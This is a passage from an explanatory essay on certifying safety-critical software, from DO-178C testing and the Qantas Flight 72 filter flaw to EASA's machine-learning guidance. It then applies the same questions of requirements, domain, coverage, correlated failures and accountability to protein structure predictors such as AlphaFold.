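| Minor | Slightly higher workload, some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 | D | None |
| No safety effect | None | No limit | E | None |

The one-in-a-billion target comes from old accident statistics. Large aircraft once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators had no count of the possible catastrophic failures on an aircraft, so they assumed about 100 for convenience and divided this rate equally among them, which gives 10⁻⁷/100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour for each.

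Engineers can calculate failure rates for physical parts because thousands of identical pumps or sensors wear out and break at a measurable rate. Software does not wear out, but a program with a mistake fails every time the same inputs and internal state occur. Its failure rate depends on how often flights produce those conditions, which nobody can know for a mistake that has not been found. Regulators therefore ask for a level of care in software development instead of a calculated failure rate. The levels run from A for the most critical functions to E for those with no effect on safety.

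### From requirement to code to test

The usual standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which sets 71 objectives for level A and 26 for level D. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes it alongside ARP4754A, which covers the development of the whole system, ARP4761A, which covers the safety assessment, and DO-254, which covers the electronic hardware.

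Developers who follow DO-178C at the higher levels turn what the system must do into high-level software requirements, refine these into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from, and then write the code. They record links from every requirement to its code and tests, and from every piece of code back to a requirement. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, engineers also check how the software responds to invalid inputs, poor sensor data and equipment failures.

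Developers write the tests from the requirements, not from the code, and then measure which parts of the code the tests exercised. If no test reached a part of the code, then a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code isn't needed to meet any requirement.

The strictest measure is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which DO-178C requires only at level A. Suppose that an aircraft may reverse its engine thrust only if the pilot has pulled a lever and at least one of the two main landing-gear legs is carrying weight. The program checks "lever AND (left OR right)". Four tests are enough for MC/DC:

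| Test | Lever pulled | Weight on left leg | Weight on right leg | Reverse thrust allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Test 1 alone makes the program carry out the command, which satisfies statement coverage. Decision coverage also requires test 2, so that the whole expression is true in one test and false in the other. But if the programmer forgot the right leg and wrote "lever AND left", both tests would still pass.

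For each condition, MC/DC requires two tests that differ only in that condition and give different results. Tests 1 and 2 do this for the lever, 1 and 3 for the left leg, and 3 and 4 for the right leg. Test 4 exposes the programmer's mistake. An expression with ten conditions needs at least 11 tests, while testing every combination would take 1,024.

MC/DC cannot reveal a condition missing from the requirement. If reverse thrust should also stay off above a certain speed but nobody wrote that down, the program still passes all four tests.

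### Why aircraft are tested at the edges of the flight envelope

The flight envelope is the set of speeds, altitudes and loads within which an aircraft may fly. Much of flight testing takes place at its edges, because the forces on an aircraft mostly grow steadily towards them. At a given altitude, for example, air pressure on the structure rises with the square of speed. A large airliner's wings must carry at least 2.5 times the load of level flight, and the manufacturer shows in ground tests that they can withstand 1.5 times that limit. Wings that withstand the highest load will also withstand every smaller load of the same kind, so one test at the edge covers much of the envelope's interior.

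One exception to the principle is flutter, a vibration that draws energy from the airflow. It can begin abruptly at a particular speed, so test pilots approach the highest speeds in small steps.

Software has no comparable physical continuity. A program can work for inputs of 99 and 101 and fail at 100, perhaps because 100 triggers a rarely used branch or a division by zero. Tests at the largest and smallest permitted values catch common mistakes but do not guarantee correct behaviour in between.

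### Why testing cannot show one failure in a billion hours

In 1993, two papers showed that no practical amount of testing can demonstrate that software meets the catastrophic-failure target. The first was *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* by Butler and Finelli of NASA. The basic arithmetic is the zero-failure bound, applied to hours instead of proteins. Being 95% confident that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour requires 3/10⁻⁹, or 3 billion, hours without a failure. Running day and night, one computer would need about 342,000 years, and a thousand computers would need about 342 years. The simulated flights would also have to resemble real ones in every respect that matters, and any change to the software would, strictly speaking, restart the count.

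Butler and Finelli also considered two ways to avoid such long tests. One was to use reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how the time between failures lengthens as programmers fix mistakes. But these models would have to extrapolate several orders of magnitude beyond the data.

Another approach is to have separate teams write two versions of a program. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion. Confirming that rate for each version takes about 300,000 hours of testing, which is feasible. But the calculation assumes independence, and demonstrating that the two versions almost never fail together takes as long as testing one program to the full target. The assumption also failed in an experiment that Knight and Leveson published in 1986, in which 27 separately written versions of one program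 ran a million tests and failed together far more often than independence would predict.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* by Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what a person should believe after a successful test. Suppose failures occur at a constant rate λ, so that the probability of none in t hours is e^(−λt), and this person starts with no preference between possible values of λ. After t hours without a failure, the probability density for λ is t × e^(−λt), so low rates have become more likely. The probability of surviving another s hours is then

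∫ e^(−λs) × t e^(−λt) dλ = t/(t + s)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program therefore has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000. For the probability of failure in the next hour to be one in a billion, the program must have run for about a billion hours without failure. Someone who claims such reliability after a test of practical length must have been nearly convinced of it before the test. Littlewood and Strigini looked for evidence that could justify such a strong prior belief and found no kind that was adequate.

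### Process, redundancy and service record

Aviation relies on other evidence to fill this gap. Much of it comes from the development process, since careful requirements, independent reviews and thorough tests should leave few mistakes. But no formula connects the 71 objectives to a failure rate. Completing the most demanding process, Level A, does not demonstrate that software fails only once in a billion hours.

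Redundancy works well against random faults in physical parts. If two sensors each fail once in 100,000 hours for unrelated reasons, both will very rarely fail in the same hour. Redundancy works much less well against common-cause failures, in which supposedly independent systems fail together for the same reason. Three computers running the same program on the same inputs will make the same mistake. Manufacturers therefore sometimes add backups with different hardware and software. The Airbus A330, for example, has three primary flight-control computers and two secondary ones of a different design.

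Service records also provide evidence, but only after aircraft have carried passengers. If a fleet has flown 28 million hours without a particular failure, the zero-failure bound puts the rate of that failure below about one in 9 million hours. This upper bound is still around 100 times the limit for catastrophic failures.

### The rare case on Qantas Flight 72

The A330 and its sister model, the A340, had flown about that long when the combination of process, redundancy and experience failed to catch a rare case. On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when it twice pitched nose-down without a command from the pilots. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau explained the cause in its final report, *In-flight upset* (2011).

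The A330 has three units that measure its movement and the surrounding air. Their measurements include the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. A wing stalls if this angle is too large, so the flight-control computers push the nose down when the angle approaches that limit.

On Flight 72, one unit began sending brief false values, or spikes. Investigators concluded that it had probably sent the value of one measurement with the label of another. For instance, the digital code for an altitude of about 37,000 feet means roughly 50 degrees when a computer reads it as an angle. The true angle of attack was about 2 degrees.

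The flight-control computers had a filter for bad data. It compared the three angles with their median, the middle value. If a unit disagreed with the median for more than a second, the computers ignored that unit for the rest of the flight. During a shorter disagreement, they held the last good value for 1.2 seconds and then returned to live data, using the average of the first two units. The failure needed two spikes with a particular spacing:

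| Time from first spike | Unit 1 | Response of the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Spike begins | Holds the last good angle |
| Before 1 second | Normal again | Does not exclude the unit, because the spike was too short |
| 1.2 seconds | Second spike | Stops holding the old value and lets the false angle through |

The computers then acted to prevent a stall that was not about to happen. A single short spike, however large, could not have caused this, and the filter would have excluded a unit with a lasting error.

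The Bureau knew of only three cases of this type of data failure in over 128 million hours of the units' operation. In more than 28 million flight hours of A330s and A340s, Flight 72 was the only known case in which the filter's flaw led to a pitch-down. At that rate, 1,000 test aircraft flying continuously would have needed about three years on average to encounter it.

The single event in 28 million hours does not show whether the aircraft met its safety target. The injuries fit the "hazardous" class, for which the limit is one failure in 10 million hours. The observed rate is below that limit, but the 95% upper bound on the true rate is above it, at about 4.7 events in 28 million hours, or one in 6 million.

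The filter worked as its designers had specified, so tracing requirements to code or running a full set of MC/DC tests would probably not have revealed the problem. The investigation found that Airbus's safety assessment in the early 1990s had not fully considered frequent spikes from one unit. Redundancy did not help either, since all three primary computers used the same filter. A test with two spikes 1.2 seconds apart would have been easy to run, but someone would have had to anticipate that pattern. Airbus later redesigned the filter.

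### Why the chain breaks for a neural network

The Flight 72 investigators could identify the rule that had let the false value through, but a neural network has no such rule to find. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* describes how this affects the usual chain of evidence. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who wrote the paper, work for the manufacturers Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace.

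A developer can still write a high-level requirement, such as "detect another aircraft at a distance of three kilometres". At the next level of detail, however, training sets the network's weights, and no weight corresponds to a requirement that a person wrote. Reviewers therefore cannot trace the requirement into the network or trace a weight back to its purpose. They also lose the usual way of finding functions that nobody asked for.

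Code coverage is also of little use for neural networks. A conventional program takes different branches for different inputs, so reaching every branch requires many tests. A typical network performs the same multiplications and additions for every input. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test can therefore reach 100% coverage, yet that test shows almost nothing about how the network behaves on other inputs.

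*Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, from the US-based engineering standards body SAE International, reviewed existing standards to find out why developers cannot reliably use them for AI. The review was the first step towards a new standard.

### EASA's objectives for machine learning

The most detailed official attempt to replace the broken links is Issue 2 of a concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, published in March 2024. At Level 1, AI assists a person, and at Level 2 it works with a person and may take some decisions under supervision. (These levels are separate from the software levels A to E.) The paper is not binding, but developers can use it to prepare for approval.

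Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with design steps down one side and the matching checks up the other. EASA's process adds a second V for the learned component, which makes a W. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau et al., 2024) lists its steps. Developers collect and prepare data, choose a training method, train the network and test it on data they set aside. They then convert the network to run on the aircraft's hardware and check it again, because the conversion can change its behaviour. Finally, an independent reviewer checks that the developers used the data correctly.

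EASA (2024), in slides for a conference on the research behind the paper, set out the main technical objectives:

| Topic | What the developer should provide | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | The parameters of the operational design domain | DA-03 |
| Data | Quality requirements, and evidence that the data meet them and suit the domain | DA-04, DM-07, DM-08 |
| Generalisation | Quantified guarantees, then a check of these on test data | LM-04, LM-14 |
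| Stability and robustness | Acceptable limits, and tests with small changes and adverse conditions | LM-02, LM-11 to LM-13 |

The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated range of conditions within which a learned component should work. For a camera that helps a pilot land, it might include the distance to the runway, the visibility and the angle of the sun. Like an aircraft's flight envelope, the ODD sets limits, but it also has to state how often different conditions occur, since this affects what the network learns. Werner and colleagues warn that for cars, the term covers the conditions for the whole vehicle. EASA calls those whole-vehicle conditions the operational domain and uses ODD only for the learned component, whose conditions need to be described in finer detail.

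EASA wants the data to be complete and representative. Complete data include all relevant combinations of conditions, while representative data contain them in the right proportions. A set of landing images could include every kind of weather and still be unrepresentative if half the images show fog.

Generalisation means performing well on new examples from the same domain. Developers can get one kind of guarantee of this from test data alone. For n independent test examples, Hoeffding's inequality states that the probability of the true error rate differing from the measured one by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Setting this probability to 5% gives n = 1.84/ε². Developers therefore need about 18,400 examples to show that the measured rate is within 1 percentage point of the true one, and about 184 million to show that it is within 0.01 points. The zero-failure bound needs fewer examples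 if the network makes no errors at all, but neither bound comes close to showing a rate of one failure in a billion. Both also assume that the test examples come from the conditions in which the network will operate.

The system therefore needs a monitor that checks whether it is still inside its ODD. This is simple for altitude, which a computer can check against two limits, but much harder for a camera image. Cima and colleagues call it essential to check that inputs fit the distribution identified during development, because the performance guarantees depend on that fit. Part of the problem then moves to the monitor, which has the same limits as any other detector of unfamiliar inputs.

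Monitoring continues after approval. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, suggests asking developers how they will detect falling performance and changes in the data once the system is in service. Systems should also record data for this purpose and for accident investigations.

EASA's conference paper treats AI tools that organisations use on the ground according to how much people rely on their output. A tool may need no approval if people fully and independently verify its output. If they use unverified output in work that affects safety, the tool has to be assessed to a standard that matches the risk.

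### What the MLEAP project could achieve

EASA commissioned a research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find practical ways of meeting these objectives. It ran from May 2022 to May 2024 with €1.475 million from the EU. Airbus Protect, the French testing institute LNE and the formal methods specialist Numalis carried out the work. The results are the partners' own and are not binding on EASA.

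The summary by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, in *MLEAP*, describes three test cases:

| Task | Target | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing air traffic control speech | At most 10% of words wrong | Noise, accents, fast speech |
| Finding dents and lightning damage in photographs | 95% accuracy | Lighting, blur, weather |
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | Reproduce the reference tables | Fitting large tables closely |

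The project made some progress on completeness and representativeness. Galibert and colleagues identified more than 15 factors that influence these properties and drew up a guide to possible methods from over 80 references. Methods for tables of numbers and for images gave useful information, but those for speech did not.

None of the methods measured completeness or representativeness directly. Ideally, each method would isolate one factor, but none could isolate even a subset. Galibert and colleagues call the information from all the methods "fuzzy" and say experts must interpret it. They still consider the results encouraging, because the methods can structure an assessment even though no single one is enough.

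The project warned that developers can misunderstand the theoretical bounds on generalisation. Some bounds measure a network's complexity by the size of its weights, and these correlate negatively with generalisation. A developer who used such a bound to choose between networks could pick the worse one. The project also found common practical faults, such as a poor split between training and test data.

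MLEAP showed that developers can assemble organised evidence for these objectives, using expert judgement at many points. It found no measurement that could determine whether a data set is good enough.

ACAS Xu is the most favourable of the three cases because reference tables specify the right answer. Werner and colleagues describe a hybrid design in which networks compress these tables to fit into an aircraft's memory. The compression loses some information, so a "safety net" keeps the result correct. Speech and damage inspection have no complete table of right answers.

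### Covering a domain with many dimensions

Even where the conditions are simple numbers, they produce a huge number of combinations. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, tried to turn EASA's demand for completeness into a count. They used VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, the intruder. They divided the range of each variable into bins:

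| Variable | Range | Bins | Bins after simplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | −1,500 to 1,500 feet | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 32 |
| Intruder's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 seconds | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advice | Nine options | 9 | 1 |
| Combinations | | 55,296,000 | 192,000 |

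Most of the reduction comes from two simplifications. The intruder always flies level in the simulated encounters, so its vertical speed needs only one bin. Stefani and colleagues also merged the nine options for previous advice, because they do not describe the positions of the aircraft.

They then removed combinations that could not lead to a collision or were moving away from one. With t seconds left and a vertical speed of at most 3,200 feet per minute, or 53 feet per second, the aircraft can come within 100 feet of the intruder's altitude only if their present altitudes differ by no more than

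100 + 53t feet

With 10 seconds left, this is about 630 feet, so they excluded combinations with a larger difference. With about 26 seconds or more left, the whole range of altitudes remains relevant. They also excluded encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically. These exclusions left 76,416 combinations.

Existing simulations had produced 1.97 million rows of data, but these covered only 2,001 of the combinations, or 2.62%. Nobody had designed the simulations to cover the domain, so the low figure is unsurprising, but it shows that a very large data set can miss almost all of a small domain. The method also lists the missing combinations, which developers can use to create new tests.

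Stefani and colleagues write that their reduction preserves every combination relevant to safety, but this depends on the simplifications. Allowing the intruder to climb or descend restores its 32 bins and increases the number of combinations from 192,000 to about 6.1 million. The system's previous advice is also an input, so it might respond correctly after one piece of advice and wrongly after another. Leaving out aircraft that are moving apart assumes that the system will not tell one to turn back towards the other, a mistake the test should look for.

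Full coverage would not show that the system works, because a bin counts as covered if it contains a single example, whatever advice the system gave there. Stefani and colleagues describe coverage as necessary but not sufficient for safety. The system might also behave differently at two points in the same bin. Smaller bins reduce this risk but create more combinations to cover. Halving the width of every bin doubles the number of combinations for one variable and multiplies it by about a thousand for ten.

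For larger domains, they suggest leaving out very improbable combinations if the certification authority agrees. This would make many problems manageable, but it could easily have excluded two data spikes 1.2 seconds apart.

In *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) assess representativeness by first finding a target distribution for each variable. They prefer to base the target on real flight data, then simulations, then a physically reasonable assumption and finally expert opinion. The target can therefore be a guess, in which case a good match shows only that the data agree with the guess.

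EASA's guidance suggests comparing the data with the target distribution using standard statistical tests such as chi-squared. But for a given difference, chi-squared grows in proportion to the number of examples, so a large data set can fail the test over a trivial difference. Suppose that half of all encounters should involve a climbing aircraft and the data contain 50.5%. Chi-squared is 0.1 with 1,000 examples, well below the usual limit of 3.84, but rises to 197 with 1.97 million.

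Stefani and colleagues therefore use measures that do not grow in this way, including the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P × ln(P/Q)

P is the target share for each bin and Q is the share in the data. If the target is 50% climbing and 50% descending but the data contain 80% and 20%, D is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.22. On their scale this is "moderate", and they would recommend collecting more of the underrepresented cases. They proposed the scale themselves because EASA sets no limits.

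They make this comparison one variable at a time, so the data can match every target and still have the wrong combinations. For example, high and low altitudes might each appear in the right proportion, and fast and slow descents might too, without a single fast descent at low altitude. A separate completeness check could find the missing combination, but neither check shows that all combinations occur in the right proportions. Stefani and colleagues conclude that demonstrating sufficient coverage remains largely unresolved in practice.

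### Rules, standards and approvals in late 2026

European rules for learned components were still at the proposal stage in late 2026. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. It sets general standards for AI that assists people or works with them, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the public could comment until March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will apply those standards to particular areas of aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that EASA planned to issue it in 2026.

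The technical guidance is changing faster than the rules. EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper in June and invited comments until 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to Level 3 systems, which may operate with no person present.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started from individual products. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that it uses existing rules where it can and settles new questions case by case in documents called issue papers. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA favours beginning with low-criticality functions and with networks that stop learning before they enter service.

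SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, are writing a joint standard that both regulators could use, called ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe. Its publication date has slipped repeatedly. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, once gave a target of December 2025. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on the draft in August 2025, and that month SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) told an FAA meeting that they were aiming for June 2026. A later EUROCAE list apparently moves the target to December 2026, with supporting information to follow in June 2027.

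The clearest progress towards an approval has been with a small network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. It replaces a conventional algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its ODD, the training data and process, and the test results. The two then agreed on how such evidence could satisfy the existing rules, and the FAA recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper. The agreement covers what Collins has to show and is not an approval of the finished product. This account comes from Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins.

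The network is also an easy case because the pilot can ignore its advice and developers can presumably check its answers against the algorithm it replaces. Its software level is D, so DO-178C does not require code coverage or links to low-level requirements, the two parts of the chain that do not work for a neural network.

In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected the first AI applications in Europe to warn of runway overruns and the next to detect other aircraft. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025, but EASA does not seem to have announced any by September 2026, when AVweb described developers who were still demonstrating their systems.

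EASA has said it will not initially accept learned components at levels A or B, and developers cannot claim a lower level merely because the network is a small part of a larger system. For now, this keeps neural networks out of functions whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous, so no regulator has yet had to decide what evidence would show that a network fails less than once in a billion hours.

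## Aviation's questions put to a structure predictor

No regulator has to approve a structure predictor before biologists use it. One can still ask about AlphaFold what an aviation authority would ask about a flight-control computer:

| Question | Aircraft system | Structure predictor |
|---|---|---|
| What must it do? | Written requirements | Warnings about use, but no required accuracy |
| In what domain? | Flight envelope or operational design domain | Limits on input size and permitted uses, none on how unfamiliar a protein is |
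| How well do tests cover the domain? | Tests for each requirement, with measured code coverage | Thousands of recent PDB chains, very few orphans |
| What failure rate is tolerable? | Depends on severity, down to one in a billion flight hours | None stated |
| What independent check exists? | Backups of a different design, independent reviewers | Experiments, and other networks trained on the same database |
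| Who answers for it after release? | The manufacturer, supervised by an authority | Two contact addresses |

### Requirement, domain and coverage

The published terms focus more on what AlphaFold is not for than on what it must do. EMBL-EBI's *License and Disclaimer* limits the database to "theoretical modelling only" and gives no warranty. According to EMBL-EBI's *Interpreting results from AlphaFold Server*, AlphaFold3 is not intended, validated or approved for clinical use. Google DeepMind (2024) describes the published code as "not an officially supported Google product".

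For ordinary proteins, one could write a testable requirement. For example, it might require that at least 95% of models with an average pLDDT above 80 have the right fold, for natural single-domain proteins of 80 to 400 residues with an MSA depth above 100. By the zero-failure bound, testing 60 independent proteins without a failure would support this, and the PDB has far more than 60. Orphans are much harder to test because, although the benchmark of 77 would be large enough, the networks had probably trained on many of those structures.

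The AlphaFold server's input limits have little to do with accuracy. EMBL-EBI gives a maximum of 5,000 tokens, where a token is one residue, one nucleotide or one ligand atom, and a minimum chain length of four. Other limits are legal, such as a ban on commercial use. The closest thing to a stated domain is a warning in an EMBL-EBI training course. It lists orphan proteins, which the server still accepts, among the targets that are difficult for AlphaFold3, and suggests generating many predictions for them.

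MSA depth would be an obvious parameter for a proper domain. Users of the database can now check it, because EMBL announced that the alignment behind each prediction is available for download. Depth alone would not be enough, since the shortened myoglobin has many related sequences. The domain would also need parameters for how the protein differs from its closest training structure and, for complexes, how closely the ligand's pose resembles those in the training data.

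With such parameters, one could count coverage as the collision-avoidance researchers did. Four ranges of depth, five of length, three levels of fold similarity and four kinds of protein would give 240 combinations. Anyone could then list which of them contain recent experimental structures. At present, CASP and CAMEO test predictors on whatever structures laboratories happen to solve. Under CAMEO's *Terms and Conditions*, prediction servers agree to have their results displayed publicly alongside those of others.

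### A tolerable failure rate

Aviation limits failure rates according to severity. A biologist can similarly use the cost of an error to decide whether to check a predicted structure. If checking the structure costs c and acting on a wrong one costs L, the check is worthwhile when the probability that the structure is wrong is above c/L.

Suppose a check costs $5,000. If a wrong model would waste $20,000 of laboratory work, the biologist can skip the check as long as fewer than 25% of such models are wrong. If it would ruin a $5 million project, the limit is 0.1%. Even a perfect score on all 77 benchmark orphans would only show that the failure rate is below about 4%. So for orphans, statistics could at best justify skipping the check when mistakes cost fairly little.

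### Checks that fail together

The easiest check is to run a second network and see whether it agrees with the first. Some software engineers proposed a similar check to simplify testing. Two teams would write a program separately, both versions would be run on many inputs, and the output would be treated as correct wherever the versions agreed. Either check works only if the two networks or programs rarely make the same mistake, so common-cause failures must be rare.

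Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random test cases before it was accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on the same million cases and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

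The versions were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the cases. If the failures were independent, the expected number of cases in which at least two versions failed would be

n × (1 − P₀ − P₁)

where n is a million, P₀ is the probability that no version fails on a given case and P₁ the probability that exactly one does. The observed failure rates give about 126. The actual number was 1,255, ten times as many, and on two cases eight versions failed at once.

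The shared faults that Knight and Leveson analysed first all involved versions from both universities, so the students had not simply picked up bad habits from the same teachers. One part of the task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. The mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

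The programs were short (327 to 1,004 lines), and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that separate versions may be less reliable together than they would be if they failed independently, not that they are useless. Supporters of the method criticized the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

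Structure predictors have more in common than the students' programs did, since they all learn from the PDB and some build on each other's designs or predictions. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Three networks each predict the wrong structure for 200 of 1,000 proteins. In one scenario, their errors are all independent. In the other, all three predict the same wrong structure for 100 of the proteins, perhaps because each has a close relative in the PDB with a different shape, and the remaining errors are independent. The example assumes that networks that err independently on the same protein predict different wrong structures.

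| Out of 1,000 proteins | All errors independent | Half of each network's errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 512 | 632 |
| All three wrong | 8 | 101 |
| All three agree on a wrong structure | About 0 | 100 |
| Share of agreed structures that are wrong | About 0% | 14% |

Agreement between the three predictors would be almost conclusive if their errors were independent. If half of their errors are shared, agreement reduces the chance of a wrong structure only from 20% to 14%. The real share could be higher or lower than half, but it is not zero, since four networks predicted the same wrong structure for the U1A variant with charged residues in its core. One could estimate the share by counting joint failures on recent PDB structures, much as Knight and Leveson did, though the result might not hold for orphan proteins.

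Physical simulations depend less on the PDB, but measuring the protein itself is a much more independent check.

### Responsibility after release

Airbus redesigned the faulty filter after Qantas Flight 72, but aviation does not rely on manufacturers to make such repairs voluntarily. The company that holds the approval for an aircraft type must collect and investigate reports of dangerous faults, and the authority can order operators to fix them. These continuing airworthiness duties last as long as the type is in service, even if the company has stopped building it and the original designers have left.

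Nobody has comparable duties for AlphaFold. In late July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had broken up the AlphaFold team. The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic* relays that almost a quarter of the full-time DeepMind employees who wrote the original papers had left the company. Most of the authors had moved to other work inside DeepMind, including projects built on the Gemini language model, and some had gone to Isomorphic. Engadget's *Google shuts down its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold project* quotes Pushmeet Kohli, a vice president of research at DeepMind, as saying "the strategy has evolved" from the former approach of giving each project one concrete goal.

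A spokesperson told Randolph, in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, that many of the moves behind the break-up had happened more than a year earlier, and the database and prediction server were still available. EMBL-EBI (2025) had announced the renewal of its partnership with Google DeepMind the previous October.

In September 2026 Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI added a collection of viral complexes to the database, predicted with AlphaFold2 and its version for complexes. The collection includes 5,279 high-confidence pairs of different proteins and 2,749 pairs of identical ones. Viral proteins often have shallow alignments, so independent tests would be especially useful here.

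A user who finds an error can report it. EMBL-EBI's *Getting help and providing feedback* directs questions about the algorithm to Google DeepMind and questions about the database to EMBL-EBI. But no authority can require either organization to correct the network or to warn people who have already used a faulty model. By EMBL's count, more than three million people have used the database. Other laboratories have reproduced much of AlphaFold, so they could repair a fault themselves, but they are not obliged to do so.

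### The case against the comparison

A wrong predicted structure usually results in a wasted experiment. The computers on Flight 72 acted on false data within seconds, while a laboratory can spend weeks checking a predicted structure before relying on it.

Drug discovery has many such checks. Chemistry World's *Protein structure prediction is a hard problem, but even harder ones remain* argues that a structure may suggest which compounds to make next, but that chemists have to test them in the real biological system to find out whether they are any good. It puts the failure rate of drugs in clinical trials at 85% and attributes the failures to wrong targets and unforeseen effects, which a protein structure does not prevent. Drug Discovery News' *AlphaFold in drug discovery* reports that predicted binding sites are often too inaccurate for confident decisions about chemistry, so experimental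 structures remain essential.

A strict standard would also throw away useful hypotheses. Suppose the networks are right about 20 of 100 orphans. A laboratory that tests all 100 models will find those 20, while a rule requiring 95% accuracy would leave it with nothing to test. Even a mild rule, such as discarding every model that scores below 70, would have removed RoseTTAFold's accurate model of the bacterial protein TM0875.

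These are good arguments against holding every prediction to aviation's strictest standard. Aviation doesn't hold all of its own software to that standard either, since a program whose failure has no effect on safety needs no code coverage. The arguments are weaker against asking the six questions, because they depend on somebody checking the model.

In large surveys, hardly anybody tests the predictions in the laboratory. The fruit-fly study used AlphaFold2's scores to class 224 newly emerged proteins as not folded, and no laboratory is likely to test them all. Any error in those classifications therefore affects the study's conclusion about how new proteins evolve.

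A subtler problem with screening is that laboratories test only the designs the predictor accepts. Suppose 100 of 1,000 designed proteins would work and the predictor wrongly rejects 30 of them. Experiments will show which accepted designs fail, but nobody will make the 30 good designs that were rejected, so the laboratory's records will make the predictor look better than it is.

### How the FDA scales evidence to the use

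The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) draft *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) offers a way to decide how much evidence each use of an AI model needs. It covers models whose output supports a decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Some of its main ideas come from an engineering standard for physics-based models of medical devices.

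The process has seven steps. A company defines the question the model will help answer, describes the model's exact role (its "context of use") and assesses the risk. It then plans how to show that the output is credible, carries out the plan, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate for that role.

The risk depends on two things. Model influence is how much the answer relies on the model compared with other evidence, and decision consequence is how serious a wrong decision would be. The draft gives two invented examples:

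| Model's role | Influence | Consequence | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding, with no other evidence, which trial participants can go home after a drug that may cause a life-threatening reaction | High | High | High |
| Checking from images that vials contain the right volume, while staff also measure a sample from each batch | Low | High | Medium |

The independent measurement lowers the risk in the second example even though the model is no more accurate. Higher risk calls for stricter performance criteria and more detailed evidence. If the evidence is too weak, the company can add other kinds of evidence, test more rigorously, train on more data, introduce controls, change the modelling approach, or give the model a smaller role or none. The FDA also wants test data that are independent of the training data and suit the model's role, and monitoring of models that stay in use. Unlike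 aviation's guidance, the draft does not assign a numerical failure rate to each level of risk.

The FDA's draft guidance also excludes drug discovery, where companies mostly use structure predictors. It would cover a prediction only if a company relied on that prediction later, for example in an argument about safety. The guidance is not binding, and in March 2026 the FDA's website still listed it as a draft "not for implementation". No final version seems to have followed.

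### A 120-residue orphan with three different models

The same reasoning applies to a single protein. Suppose a parasite makes a 120-residue protein with no known relatives, and a company is considering it for a vaccine. AlphaFold2, OmegaFold and ESMFold give it average confidence scores of 58, 61 and 44. The TM-score between any two of the predicted structures is below 0.4, so the three programs predict different folds. All the numbers in this example are invented.

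Some checks need only computing time. The biologist searches the newest databases again, because about 30 sufficiently different relatives of the protein could be enough for AlphaFold2 to find the fold. She also looks for signs that the parasite makes the protein, and runs each network many more times to see whether it keeps predicting the same shape. Suppose she finds no relatives, an earlier study detected fragments of the protein in the parasite, and the additional runs keep giving different folds.

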